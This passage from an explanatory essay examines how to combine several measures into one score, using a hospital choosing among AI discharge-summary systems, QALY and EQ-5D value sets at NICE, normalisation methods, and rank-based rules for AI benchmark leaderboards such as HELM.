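The gaps can also come from direct judgements, such as that going from the worst outcome to the middle one matters less than going from the middle one to the best. Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, builds a cardinal score from rankings and comparisons of this kind. But such a judgement doesn't correspond to any choice the hospital will have to make, so it is hard to tell whether the hospital got it right. Health economists need further conditions to multiply an index by years of life and get QALYs.

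Passing the column test doesn't make a score safe to average. Wakker points out that Debreu's additive scores are also cardinal, but only because other transformations would stop them from being sums. Two hospitals could rank known results by the same sum even if one avoided risk and the other didn't mind it. For this reason, Ha and Haddawy distinguish a value function, which ranks outcomes that are certain, from a utility function, whose average ranks gambles.

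They also give an example in which the option with better averages is worse overall. Two measures run from 0 to 1, and the value of an outcome is their product, so a 0 on either makes the outcome worthless. The first option has an even chance of scoring 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. It averages 1/2 on each measure but is always worthless. The second has a one-in-four chance of each of those outcomes and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. It averages only 5/12 on each measure, but its average value is 1/18. Discharge summaries could easily work like this. If a summary is useless when it gets a drug wrong or misses a danger, a system can have better averages on both measures and still produce fewer usable summaries. Better averages on every measure therefore reliably identify the better option only if the value is additive or, as Ha and Haddawy prove for a wider class of formulas, if the results on different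 measures are statistically independent.

A hard limit on an average breaks the independence condition. Suppose the hospital wants to spend as little as possible while flagging at least 85% of dangers on average. It prefers A to C, because C flags only 80%. Now suppose it sends half of its patients' notes to B and the other half to either A or C. Using A, it flags 93.5% of dangers at an average cost of $35, and using C, it flags 88.5% at $25. Both options meet the limit and C costs less, so the hospital now prefers C to A. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that goals like this can't be expressed as the average of one score.

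They were writing about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers in that field have long argued about whether one number is enough. Vamplew and colleagues say it isn't, in reply to a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, which held that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence in general. One of their points is that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises. If A flagged 86% of dangers instead of 90%, for example, no weighted average of accuracy and danger-flagging would put it ahead of both B and C, even though neither would beat it on both measures. Bowling and colleagues reply that a single reward that depends only on the latest step is enough if, and only if, preferences satisfy the four conditions above and a fifth about how the strength of a preference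 changes when the same event comes before both futures. Skalse and Abate show that when a goal combines several rewards, one reward can reproduce it only if the combination is a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't reproduce strict priority, except in trivial cases, and the trick with 101 doesn't help because long-run averages can take any value. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that constraints are an obstacle to using a single reward, but that having many drives is not in itself. The two sides seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a goal that breaks the conditions is a proper goal. Developers mostly use weighted sums anyway, according to the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

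### Undecided buyers and divided committees

A buyer may not know whether A is better than B. Suppose the hospital leaves cost aside and is sure only that one point of danger-flagging is worth between half a point and two points of accuracy. A and B both beat C throughout that range, but A beats B by 137 to 136.5 at the lower end and loses by 272 to 282 at the upper end. In such cases, the method in Ha and Haddawy's *A Hybrid Approach* returns one of three answers: better, worse or undetermined.

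The hospital's preference between A and B is undetermined, which is different from a tie, as it was with options that dominance can't separate. Any single score must either put one above the other or give them the same value, so it can't be ordinally equivalent to preferences like these. It can still match every preference the hospital does have. The plain average does, but it also puts B above A, which a reader could easily mistake for the hospital's considered view.

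Mathematicians handle this by using a set of scores and calling x at least as good as y only when x scores at least as high as y on every score in the set. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) cites a theorem of this type. For the hospital, the set would contain one score for each trade-off rate it considers acceptable. The hospital may not need to narrow the set very far. If it can say that it prefers 90% accuracy and 92% danger-flagging to 92% accuracy and 90% danger-flagging, then a point of danger-flagging must be worth more than a point of accuracy, and B beats A at every rate that remains.

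Members of a committee may disagree even if each has complete preferences. No index can match both a doctor who prefers B to A and a finance director who prefers A to B. But if they agree on the best system and disagree only about the others, one index can still pick that system.

Voting can produce preferences that no score can match. Suppose one committee member ranks the systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No score can fit this cycle, and Arrow's theorem shows that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

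In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that applies if the committee insists on a score that it can average. As Skalse and Abate present it, the theorem assumes that a utility function describes each member's preferences and another describes the group's, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and its assumptions allow the doctor's weight to be zero.

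## Setting the weights, and what health economics has learned

If its preferences fit a plain sum, the hospital still has to decide how much of one measure it would give up for another. Suppose it would pay $3 more per 1,000 summaries for each extra percentage point of accuracy and $2 more for each point of danger-flagging. A system's score is then 3 × accuracy + 2 × danger-flagging − cost.

| System | Accuracy at $3 a point | Danger-flagging at $2 a point | Cost | Score |
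|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $276 | $180 | $40 | 416 |
| B | $264 | $194 | $30 | 428 |
| C | $285 | $160 | $20 | 425 |
| D | $210 | $190 | $35 | 365 |

B comes first, as it did with the plain average, but C now ranks above A. The gaps between the scores are in dollars, so A's maker would have to cut its price by more than $12 to win the order, and C's maker by more than $3. The scores themselves mean less, because the formula measures each system against an imaginary one that gets everything wrong and costs nothing. B's score of $428 is therefore not what a buyer would pay for it.

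### Units and ranges

The rates of $3 and $2 depend on what a point measures, so they don't show that accuracy is one and a half times as important as danger-flagging. One point of accuracy is ten summaries in every 1,000, so the hospital is paying 30 cents to prevent each summary with a factual error. If 5% of patients are high-risk, one point of danger-flagging is half a missed danger per 1,000 summaries, or $4 to prevent each one. Measured per error, a missed danger has about 13 times the weight of a faulty summary, but the hospital's preferences and the ranking are the same.

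This conversion also helps check the rates. A hospital may be comfortable with $2 a point until it sees that it has valued a missed danger at $4, enough for perhaps two or three minutes of a doctor's time. If it then multiplied both rates by ten, B would stay first and A would move back ahead of C.

The hospital can find its rates by asking how much more it would pay for a system that is one point better on one measure and otherwise the same. Choosing between B and C requires trading missed dangers against accuracy and money, even though some people object to putting a price on a missed danger. If the hospital states the price, its doctors can challenge it.

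Someone who finds it hard to name prices can use swing weighting. With D gone, the hospital imagines a system that has the worst remaining result on every measure: 88% accuracy, 80% danger-flagging and a cost of $40. It then picks the one measure it would most like to improve to the best remaining result. Suppose it picks danger-flagging and gives 100 points to the swing from 80% to 97%. It then gives 62 points to the swing in accuracy from 88% to 95%, and 59 to the fall in cost from $40 to $20. If $20 is worth 59 points, 100 points are worth about $34, which is $2 for each of the 17 percentage points of danger-flagging. Likewise, 62 points are worth about $21, or $3 for each of the seven percentage points of accuracy. If the hospital's answers are consistent, this method gives the same rates as pricing.

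As shares of the total, the swings are 45% for danger-flagging, 28% for accuracy and 27% for cost. Danger-flagging has the largest share, even though a point of it is worth less than a point of accuracy, because the systems differ more on it. If D returns to the comparison with its 70% accuracy, the swing in accuracy grows from seven points to 25 and its share rises to 58%, while danger-flagging's share falls to 26%. The hospital would still pay the same amount as before for a point of either.

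A percentage weight is therefore meaningless without the range it applies to. Suppose the hospital worked out its percentages with D on the list, then dropped D and rescaled each measure to run from the worst remaining result to the best, but kept the old percentages. C would then come first and B last. Asking a committee how important accuracy is, without giving a range, can easily lead to the same mistake, because each member will have a different range in mind.

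### From a questionnaire to a QALY

Health economists have been asking the public to make such trade-offs for decades, and in England the answers affect which treatments patients can get. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. It prefers to measure adults' health with the EQ-5D, the questionnaire that Devlin and colleagues used to classify the results of operations. A newer version has five possible answers to each question, up from three. With five questions, that makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

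Researchers use a value set to turn a profile into a number. A value set is a table of weights, usually derived from a survey of the general public. Many of these surveys use time trade-off, in which an interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If ten years in the state are as good as six years in full health, the state's value is 6/10 = 0.6.

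Some health states seem worse than being dead. For these, the newer surveys describe ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. A respondent who considers those twenty years as good as six healthy years gives the state a value of −0.4, because the ten bad years cancel out four of the healthy ones.

In a discrete-choice survey, respondents see two health states and pick the better one. Their choices show how much each problem matters relative to the others, but not where death belongs on the scale. The value set produced for England in 2018 therefore combined such choices with time trade-off.

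No survey can cover every health state. *A comparison of European, Polish, Slovenian and British EQ-5D-3L value sets* (Zrubka, Beretzky and colleagues, 2019) describes the British survey of 1993, in which 2,997 people valued 13 states each, covering 42 of the 243 states in the three-level EQ-5D. A statistical model estimated values for the rest, and the economist Paul Dolan published the resulting value set in 1997.

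Dolan's value set starts from 1 for full health and subtracts an amount for each problem. For the profile 21232, it subtracts 0.069 for some trouble walking, 0.036 for some trouble with usual activities, 0.386 for extreme pain or discomfort and 0.071 for some anxiety or depression. It subtracts another 0.081 because the person has at least one problem, and 0.269 because at least one problem is extreme. That leaves 0.088, so a year in this state is worth about as much as a month in full health.

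The 0.269 is the kind of interaction that rules out a plain sum. Going from some pain to extreme pain lowers the score by 0.532 when no other problem is extreme, but by only 0.263 when another already is.

Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying the index for each health state by the number of years spent in it, then adding up the results. A treatment that raises a patient's index from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds 2 QALYs. If it costs £40,000 more than the alternative, each extra QALY costs £20,000. NICE can compare that figure with the cost per QALY of a drug for a different illness.

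### When QALYs match people's choices

Multiplying years by an index requires substantial assumptions about people's attitudes to time and risk. In 1980, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein worked out when QALYs rank gambles on health as the person concerned would. They considered health states that stay the same until death, and found that the person's preferences must meet three conditions in addition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

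Under utility independence, a person's attitude to gambles on quality of life doesn't depend on how long they have to live, and their attitude to gambles on length of life doesn't depend on their health. Suppose a patient is indifferent between ten years in chronic pain and an operation with a 70% chance of ten healthy years and a 30% chance of immediate death. If the patient had 30 years to live instead of ten, they would still have to be indifferent at 70%.

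Constant proportional trade-off means that someone who would give up 4 years out of 10 to be free of pain would also give up 12 out of 30. Risk neutrality over life years means that a coin toss between living 10 years and living 30 is exactly as good as 20 years for certain. If all three conditions hold, the utility of T years in health state Q is V(Q) × T, where V(Q) is the weight of the state.

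Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a shorter derivation. If a person is risk-neutral in every health state, a graph of utility against years of life is a straight line for each state, so utility has the form C(Q) + V(Q) × T. The starting height, C(Q), must be the same for every state, because someone with no years left to live has no reason to care which state they would have spent them in. Subtracting this constant doesn't affect any choice and leaves V(Q) × T. Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off then follow, so anyone who criticizes QALYs by rejecting either condition must also reject risk neutrality.

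Most people would rather not gamble with their remaining years, so risk neutrality is easy to reject. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several studies that found it doesn't hold, and conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation. Discounting later years helps somewhat, because a person who is risk neutral about discounted years will avoid risks with actual ones. We can also drop risk neutrality and keep the other two conditions, which gives a utility of (T × w)ʳ, where w is the time trade-off weight and r describes the person's attitude to risk. With r = 1/2, the coin toss between ten and 30 healthy years is worth about 18.7 healthy years for certain, instead of 20.

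Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested those first two conditions in *The Validity of QALYs*, with 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam. The students valued health states based on back pain and rheumatism. They answered time trade-off questions for the same state over 10 years and over 30. They also answered standard-gamble questions, which ask what chance of full health would make a treatment that otherwise causes immediate death as good as staying in the state. If both conditions hold, the weights for 10 and 30 years should be equal. Students who found it hard to settle on one answer could mark a range, and the researchers checked whether the ranges for 10 and 30 years overlapped.

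| Condition | Satisfied exactly (%) | Allowing for ranges the students gave (%) | With assumed ranges for the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional trade-off | 22.7 | 37.0 | 90.1 |
| Utility independence | 13.4 | 18.0 | 75.6 |
| Both | 5.8 | 10.5 | 68.6 |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on an assumption. Most students gave no range, so Bleichrodt and Johannesson assigned them one of 0.075 either way for time trade-off and 0.05 either way for the standard gamble. They had some reason to, because few students can have been certain how many years of life they would trade for a healthy back. But if the answers are taken at face value, only about one student in ten satisfied both conditions.

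The averages may matter more for public decisions. For the milder state, the average time trade-off weight was 0.79 over ten years and 0.78 over 30, because students' errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The average standard-gamble weight fell from 0.90 over ten years to 0.85 over 30, so utility independence did not hold even on average. The difference between the two ten-year weights, 0.79 and 0.90, is also a problem for QALYs, since risk-neutral people should give the same weight by either method.

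Fixed weights work less well for severe illness. *QALYs and HYEs* (Bleichrodt, 1995) describes a study by Sutherland and colleagues in which most people preferred three months of survival to immediate death, even in highly disabling states. For the worst states, most preferred immediate death to living eight years in them. No fixed weight can express both preferences, because a positive weight makes eight years better than three months and a negative weight makes three months worse than death.

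### Healthy-years equivalents

In 1989, Mehrez and Gafni proposed a rival index, the healthy-years equivalent, that avoids fixed weights. It is the number of years in full health that a person would consider exactly as good as a given course of life. Someone might say that three months in a terrible state are worth two healthy weeks and still refuse eight years in that state. People value each course of life separately, so researchers don't have to assume that a weight for three months also applies to eight years.

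Critics replied that Mehrez and Gafni's method, which asks people about two gambles in turn, was just a complicated way to ask a time trade-off question. Bleichrodt agrees that the two methods should give the same number if a person's preferences are transitive and more healthy years are always better. But he denies that this makes healthy-years equivalents the same as QALYs. Using QALYs involves taking a weight from one length of time, such as ten years, and applying it to two years or 30, which requires the conditions above. Critics also claimed that healthy-years equivalents assume risk neutrality. That would be true if people averaged them over gambles, but Bleichrodt treats them as an input to a person's utility function, which can take whatever shape fits that person's attitude to risk.

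The remaining objection is practical. A treatment with several possible outcomes can lead to many different courses of life, and respondents would have to value each one. Mehrez and Gafni suggested an approximation, but it loses some of the precision that justified using their index. Public decisions also need a rule for combining different people's valuations, and Bleichrodt points out that the available rules bring back restrictions on individual preferences.

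He proposes a compromise that multiplies values across years instead of adding them. It requires asking people one extra question: what chance of full health for the rest of your life, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as one healthy year for certain? The compromise allows for people who dislike betting their whole future on a single outcome, but it still assumes a weaker form of independence between years.

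The hospital could quite feasibly value whole profiles. Its doctors could look at each of the four systems and say how much they would pay for it, without giving accuracy a weight. But someone who has to rank hundreds of models, or models that don't exist yet, needs a formula.

### The same answers under different weights

According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), NICE has required the five-level questionnaire and a new UK value set in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. The weights in this set come from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 people across the UK. Before that, NICE's *Position statement* told companies to convert five-level answers to the older three-level value set, so NICE was judging new drugs by what people had thought about health in the early 1990s. It also told companies not to use the 2018 value set for England.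 Independent reviewers had questioned the data and modelling behind that set, although others still dispute their findings.

The new weights change the cost per QALY of some drugs a great deal. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, which NICE commissioned from Navega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, reworks 39 past decisions with the new weights. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that the cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other illnesses and improve quality of life without extending it, such as those for migraine or psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. For drugs that extend life in people with other illnesses, it fell in 7 of 11 cases.

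A change in weights can lower one drug's cost per QALY and raise another's, even though neither drug has changed. Suppose an illness has an index of 0.5 under the old weights and 0.6 under the new ones. A drug that gives patients another year with the illness now yields 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, so its cost per QALY falls by a sixth. A drug that cures the illness for a year yields 0.4 instead of 0.5, so its cost per QALY rises by a quarter. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an obvious interest, but NICE also acknowledges that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off.

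Changing the value set can barely change the average score. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 people's answers with the new UK value set and the 2018 English one, and the means were 0.891 and 0.885 respectively. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, found a similarly small difference, 0.827 against 0.819, in a sample from online panels. But among people in the first sample who described their health as very bad, the means were 0.243 with the UK set and 0.313 with the English one, mainly because the UK weights penalise severe pain more heavily. A health ministry tracking the national average could use either value set, but the choice would matter to someone assessing a drug for severe pain.

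Zrubka and colleagues applied four value sets to 2,421 Hungarian patients with 18 chronic diseases and compared the burden of every pair of diseases. In 22.9% of the 153 pairs, the result depended on the value set. Usually one value set showed a significant difference and another did not, and no two value sets showed significant differences in opposite directions for any pair. The size of a benefit varied more. Curing moderate problems on all five dimensions for a year is worth 0.685 QALYs with the Slovenian weights and 0.284 with the Polish ones.

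The survey method seems to have mattered more than the country. The Slovenian and European value sets, which come from surveys in which people rated health states from 0 to 100 without giving anything up, disagreed on only 2.9% of pairs. The Polish and British value sets, both from time trade-off, disagreed on 5.6%, but the Slovenian and Polish ones disagreed on 21.2%. Teni, Rolfson and colleagues (2021), in *Concordance among Swedish, German, Danish, and UK EQ-5D-3L Value Sets*, found much the same with eight value sets and 73,523 Swedish hip patients. Value sets agreed best when they shared both a method and a type of question, either about imagined states or about people's own health. Teni and colleagues also mention earlier work on English hospitals, which found that changing the value set could lead patients to choose a different hospital.

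Even with an agreed value set, the cost per QALY doesn't settle what NICE will fund. If patients with an illness stand to lose a large number or a large share of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, a NICE committee can multiply the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7. The treatment that cost £40,000 for 2 QALYs would then count as producing up to 3.4, at about £11,800 each. The time trade-off surveys can't supply these multipliers, because respondents judge how bad a state would be for themselves, not which patients should have priority. NICE needs a further judgement about fairness, which it states openly as a separate number.

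### When weights mislead

Weights can also affect whether a difference is statistically significant. Parkin, Rice and Devlin argued in 2010 that a value set adds variation that doesn't come from the patients' answers, and can therefore bias statistical inference. Suppose 100 patients get a treatment and 100 don't. The treatment reduces pain by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on anxiety, which varies independently. If the index gives pain four times the weight of anxiety, the groups differ by 2.06 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level. With equal weights, they differ by only 1.5 standard errors, and the treatment appears not to work.

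Equal weights also determine how much irrelevant variation gets into the index, so they are not a neutral choice. Researchers can sometimes tell without weights whether a treatment helped, as with the hip replacements, but they need a value set to judge whether the change was worth the money.

When the weights don't come from anyone's preferences, a score can rise as a patient gets worse. This can happen with the SF-36, another health questionnaire, which has eight subscales and two summary scores, one for physical and one for mental health. Its designers used a statistical method that makes the two summaries uncorrelated, which gives some subscales negative weights. With the standard American weights, the physical summary rises by 4.1 points if mental health and the ability to cope with daily roles despite emotional problems each fall by one standard deviation. If the four physical subscales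 also fall by a fifth of a standard deviation each, that lowers the physical summary by 2.7 points. The patient's physical summary is then 1.4 points higher overall, although six subscales have worsened and none has improved.

Taft and colleagues pointed out such contradictions in 2001 and advised researchers to read the summary scores only together with the subscales. A reader who looks only at the physical summary will think that a patient in decline has improved. The designers could reply that they meant to separate physical from mental health, and that a sharp fall in the mental summary would reveal the problem, but this helps only readers who check both summaries. Anyone building an index can test for such contradictions by improving one measure at a time and checking that the score never falls.

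### Weights for AI systems

An AI index could copy several practices from the EQ-5D. Each value set comes with a description of who took part, what the researchers asked them and when. Researchers publish the weights and keep the original answers, so Cheng and colleagues could score a 2017 survey with weights from 2026. NICE could also find out which drugs would gain or lose before it changed the weights.

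Artificial Analysis already publishes its weights, but its weights for particular professions are based on how often a skill is needed. To find out how much accuracy a doctor would give up to catch another danger, a researcher could show doctors pairs of unnamed systems and ask which they would buy. One system might have 88% accuracy, flag 97% of dangers and cost $30, while the other has 95% accuracy, flags 80% of dangers and costs $20. With enough pairs, the researcher could estimate the trade-off rates from the doctors' choices. The value-set studies suggest that the wording of the question could matter as much as the choice of doctors, so it would be wise to try more than one method.

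The researcher would also have to decide whose preferences count. NICE wants weights from a representative sample of the public. For discharge summaries, the hospital pays, doctors correct the errors and patients are harmed by missed dangers, so the three groups may give different answers.

Benchmarks are a poor subject for such a survey. The EQ-5D has kept the same five dimensions since 1990, while Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. Few people could say what a point on a command-line test is worth to them, but doctors can say what they would give up to avoid a factual error or a missed danger. Weights on those outcomes would outlast any benchmark, though somebody would still have to measure each new system on them.

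## Putting measures on one scale and combining them

The hospital could add up its measures because its rates of $3 and $2 converted them all to dollars. Most index-makers have no such prices, and they can't add the raw figures because the winner would depend on the units. Suppose the hospital scores each system as accuracy plus danger-flagging minus cost. If cost is measured per 100 summaries, B wins with 182, against 178 for A and 173 for C. If it is measured per 10,000 summaries, cost outweighs the two percentages and C wins.

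Index-makers therefore normalise their measures first, which means converting them to a common scale. The usual methods are:

| Method | What the evaluator does | What decides the weight of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | Chooses a low and a high value in advance and scores them 0 and 1 | The distance between the anchors |
| Min-max scaling | Scores the worst result in the comparison 0 and the best 1 | The gap between the worst and best results |
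| Z-scores | Subtracts the average result and divides by the standard deviation | How widely the results spread |
| Ranks | Replaces each result with its place in the order | How many systems one point overtakes |

Evaluators often give every measure the same weight after normalising. This is less neutral than it sounds, because dividing by a range or a standard deviation has already set a trade-off rate between the measures, usually without anyone checking it.

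### A system nobody should buy changes the winner

Suppose the hospital applies min-max scaling to A, B and C and takes the plain average of the three measures. C has the best accuracy and the lowest cost but the worst danger-flagging, so it scores 1, 1 and 0 and averages 0.67. The hospital then repeats the calculation with D included.

| System | Average among A, B and C | Average with D included |
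|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | – | 0.38 |

C wins the first comparison and B wins the second, although B dominates D and the hospital would never buy it.

As with swing weighting, adding D changes the result because its accuracy of 70% widens the range of accuracy from seven points to 25. Cost still runs from $20 to $40, so a point of accuracy carries the same weight as $2.86 without D but only 80 cents with it, even though the hospital never decided to care less about accuracy. C's lead over B in accuracy therefore shrinks from the equivalent of $20 to $5.60. C still leads by $10 on cost, and B by the equivalent of $20 on danger-flagging, so C wins by $10 without D and loses by $4.40 with it.

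Z-scores have the same weakness. Among A, B and C, the average z-score is 0.37 for C and −0.04 for B. Adding D puts B ahead of C, 0.45 to 0.28.

Fixed anchors prevent this, because no system's score depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose the hospital scores accuracy from 80% to 100%, danger-flagging from 70% to 100% and cost from $60 down to $0. B then averages 0.60, C 0.58 and A 0.53, with or without D. This is the same order the hospital's prices gave, because the anchors imply the same prices. Gaining 20 points of accuracy, gaining 30 points of danger-flagging and saving $60 all raise the average equally, so a point of accuracy is worth $3 and a point of danger-flagging is worth $2. Choosing anchors and weighting the measures equally therefore sets trade-off rates, and anyone who does so should check whether those rates are acceptable.

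A result can fall outside the anchors. D's accuracy is ten points below the lower anchor, so it scores −0.5. An evaluator who dislikes negative scores may round this up to 0, but that raises D's average from 0.25 to 0.42, and an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80% would then not change the score. Keeping the negative score or setting wider anchors is safer.

*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) uses fixed anchors in one of Stanford University's HELM leaderboards. Four of the leaderboard's five tests report the percentage of correct answers. On the fifth, WildBench, other language models grade a model's replies from 1 to 10, and the leaderboard rescales the grades so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. One grade point on WildBench therefore counts as much as about 11 percentage points on any other test. Other conversions are just as natural. GPQA, a science test on the same leaderboard,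 has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. If the lower anchor were the guessing score instead of zero, each percentage point on GPQA would count for a third more than it does now.

Even with equal weights and sensible anchors, a test affects the ranking more when models' scores on it are far apart than when they are close. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first in the leaderboard's original results with an average of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, although other models beat it on four of the five tests. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to a high score on the fifth, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems.

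Some measures have no fixed scale. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, are based on contests between models, so a model's rating can change when new opponents arrive. One part of the Artificial Analysis index uses an Elo rating. Raschka notes that the company freezes the rating it uses in a model's total, while the rating on its website can keep changing. This keeps the total stable, but a reader who recalculates it from the published parts may get a slightly different number.

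### Averages, products and minimums

Once the measures share a scale, the evaluator has to choose a formula for combining them. Suppose three systems take two tests that matter equally to the buyer.

| Results | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 60 | 75 | 73.5 | 60 |
| 60 and 90 | 75 | 73.5 | 60 |
| 74 and 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

No weighted average ranks the third system first. It scores 74 whatever the weights are, while the other two score 75 with equal weights, and moving weight towards either test raises one of them further. Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that a weighted sum can't select this kind of reasonable compromise, so a buyer who wants a system without a weak spot needs another formula.

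The geometric mean of two results is the square root of their product. It favours balance because a point gained on the weaker result counts for more. With results of 90 and 60, an extra point on the second test is worth one and a half points on the first. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this is still an additive score of the kind described earlier, but it adds the logarithms of the results instead of the results themselves. A buyer whose preferences pass the column test can therefore use it.

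The geometric mean has two drawbacks. A score of 0 on one test makes the whole index 0, so a system that scores 100 and 0 ties with one that scores 1 and 0. The ranking can also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose one system scores 90 and 60 out of 100, and another scores 74 on both tests. The geometric means are about 73.5 and 74, so the balanced system ranks higher. Counted as errors, the same results are 10 and 40 for the first system and 26 and 26 for the second. The geometric means are then 20 and 26, and fewer errors are better, so the unbalanced system ranks higher. The arithmetic mean puts the unbalanced system one point ahead either way.

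The minimum goes further and ignores everything except the worst result. It can't distinguish 90 and 60 from 61 and 60, although the first pair is better on one measure and equal on the other. Breaking ties by the next-lowest result would fix that. A minimum makes sense when one failure spoils the whole job. On GDP.pdf, the test of questions about professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Suppose each task has 13 criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 92%, independently of the others. It will pass only about a third of the tasks, which is roughly Astra's score, while meeting about 92% of the criteria overall.

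These formulas need different kinds of scale. On a ratio scale, such as cost, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is arbitrary. A cardinal score has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where the zero is also arbitrary but equal gaps mean equal differences. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Roberts and colleagues require a comparison that involves several scales to stay true when each scale is changed separately in any way its type allows.

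By that standard, a weighted average needs at least interval scales, and its weights must be adjusted whenever a measure's units change. The geometric mean needs ratio scales, but the choice of units doesn't affect how systems compare, because doubling one measure for every system multiplies all their scores by the same factor. The minimum requires a judgement that 60 on one test is as good as 60 on another, but it doesn't require equal intervals within each test. Rank-based rules need only the order of the systems on each measure.

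### Whether AI capability has an interval scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A test score has equal intervals as a count of correct answers, but people care about the ability the test is meant to measure. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

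A score is linked to the ability tested, and that ability is linked to the one people care about. Scores can put systems in the right order on the ability people care about even if both links are fairly loose, but the gaps between scores match the gaps in that ability only if both links are very tight. The same gain in score can also matter more at the top of the scale or at the bottom. For an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a per cent counts. For scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of even a few per cent might be transformative, and raising it further might matter much less.

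Lewis thinks Elo ratings have the same problem. They can measure the odds of winning on a true scale, but a model that beats another at programming contests 99.9% of the time isn't a thousand times better at programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index converts test scores into capability with an S-shaped curve, so the size of its intervals depends on the curve its makers assumed. Lewis concedes that a different curve would give broadly similar results. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the current models, so a steady rise in the index could come from changes in the models, the benchmarks or both.

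He mainly criticizes the claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down, but his argument also applies to rankings. If each test gives only an order, comparing averages is meaningless, as with the square roots earlier, and rescaling just one test can change the winner. Take the system that scored 90 and 60 and the one that scored 74 on both tests. The first has the higher average, 75 to 74. Squaring each score on the second test and dividing by 100 preserves the order on that test, but the averages become 63 and 64.4, so the second system wins.

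The objection is much weaker against an index of outcomes that the hospital can value directly, such as faulty summaries and missed dangers. Cutting faulty summaries from 120 per 1,000 to 110 prevents as many as cutting them from 60 to 50. If the hospital values the two improvements differently, it can use a curved term. A buyer with only a list of academic benchmarks can't value the scores this way, and averaging them assumes that a point is worth the same at every score level and on every test.

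### Rules that use only ranks

An evaluator who distrusts the size of the gaps between scores can use only the order of the systems on each test. The mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins, averaged over the tests. A Borda count gives a system one point for each rival it beats on each test. When every system has taken every test, the two methods give the same ranking.

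The hospital compares each system with two rivals on three measures, which makes six comparisons per system. C wins four, B three and A two. Adding D raises the total to nine per system, and B and C tie with six wins each. Suppose B's maker also sells a near-copy of D, with 71% accuracy, 94% danger-flagging and a cost of $36. Adding this bad product to the list puts B in first place, with nine wins out of twelve to C's eight.

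This trick doesn't work on pairwise majority, which ranks one system above another if it is better on more of the measures, whichever other systems are in the list. C beats B on accuracy and cost, B beats A on danger-flagging and cost, and the full order is C, B, D, A. But D now ranks above A because it scores five points higher on danger-flagging and costs $5 less. Those are two small advantages, but A's 22-point lead in accuracy counts as only one. At the hospital's own prices, A is better than D by $51.

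Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, acknowledge that ranks lose information but give a good reason to use them. Earlier research found that when testers built a new version of a test, models' accuracy shifted while their order stayed much the same. Ranks also let testers combine results in different units, or from models that took different tests. The paper's method gives each model a strength, so that its chance of coming first in any group is its strength divided by the group's total strength. On ordinary benchmarks, the method closely reproduced the ranking by average score, even with 95% of the results missing. This can save money on tests, but it can't show that ranks are better than averages, because the comparison was against the average, a standard the researchers themselves call suboptimal.

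HELM has moved in the other direction, from ranking models by mean win rate in its earlier leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, to ranking them by mean score in HELM Capabilities. Xu and colleagues give two reasons: the mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. If a model gains one percentage point on one of the five tests and overtakes ten of its 21 rivals there, its mean score rises by 0.002, but its mean win rate rises by 0.095. The HELM leaderboard for Arabic, from Stanford CRFM, also reports a mean score.

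The two groups worry about different errors. Ranks change little when something affects all models alike, such as a harder set of questions, but averages are less sensitive to small chance differences between nearly equal models.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

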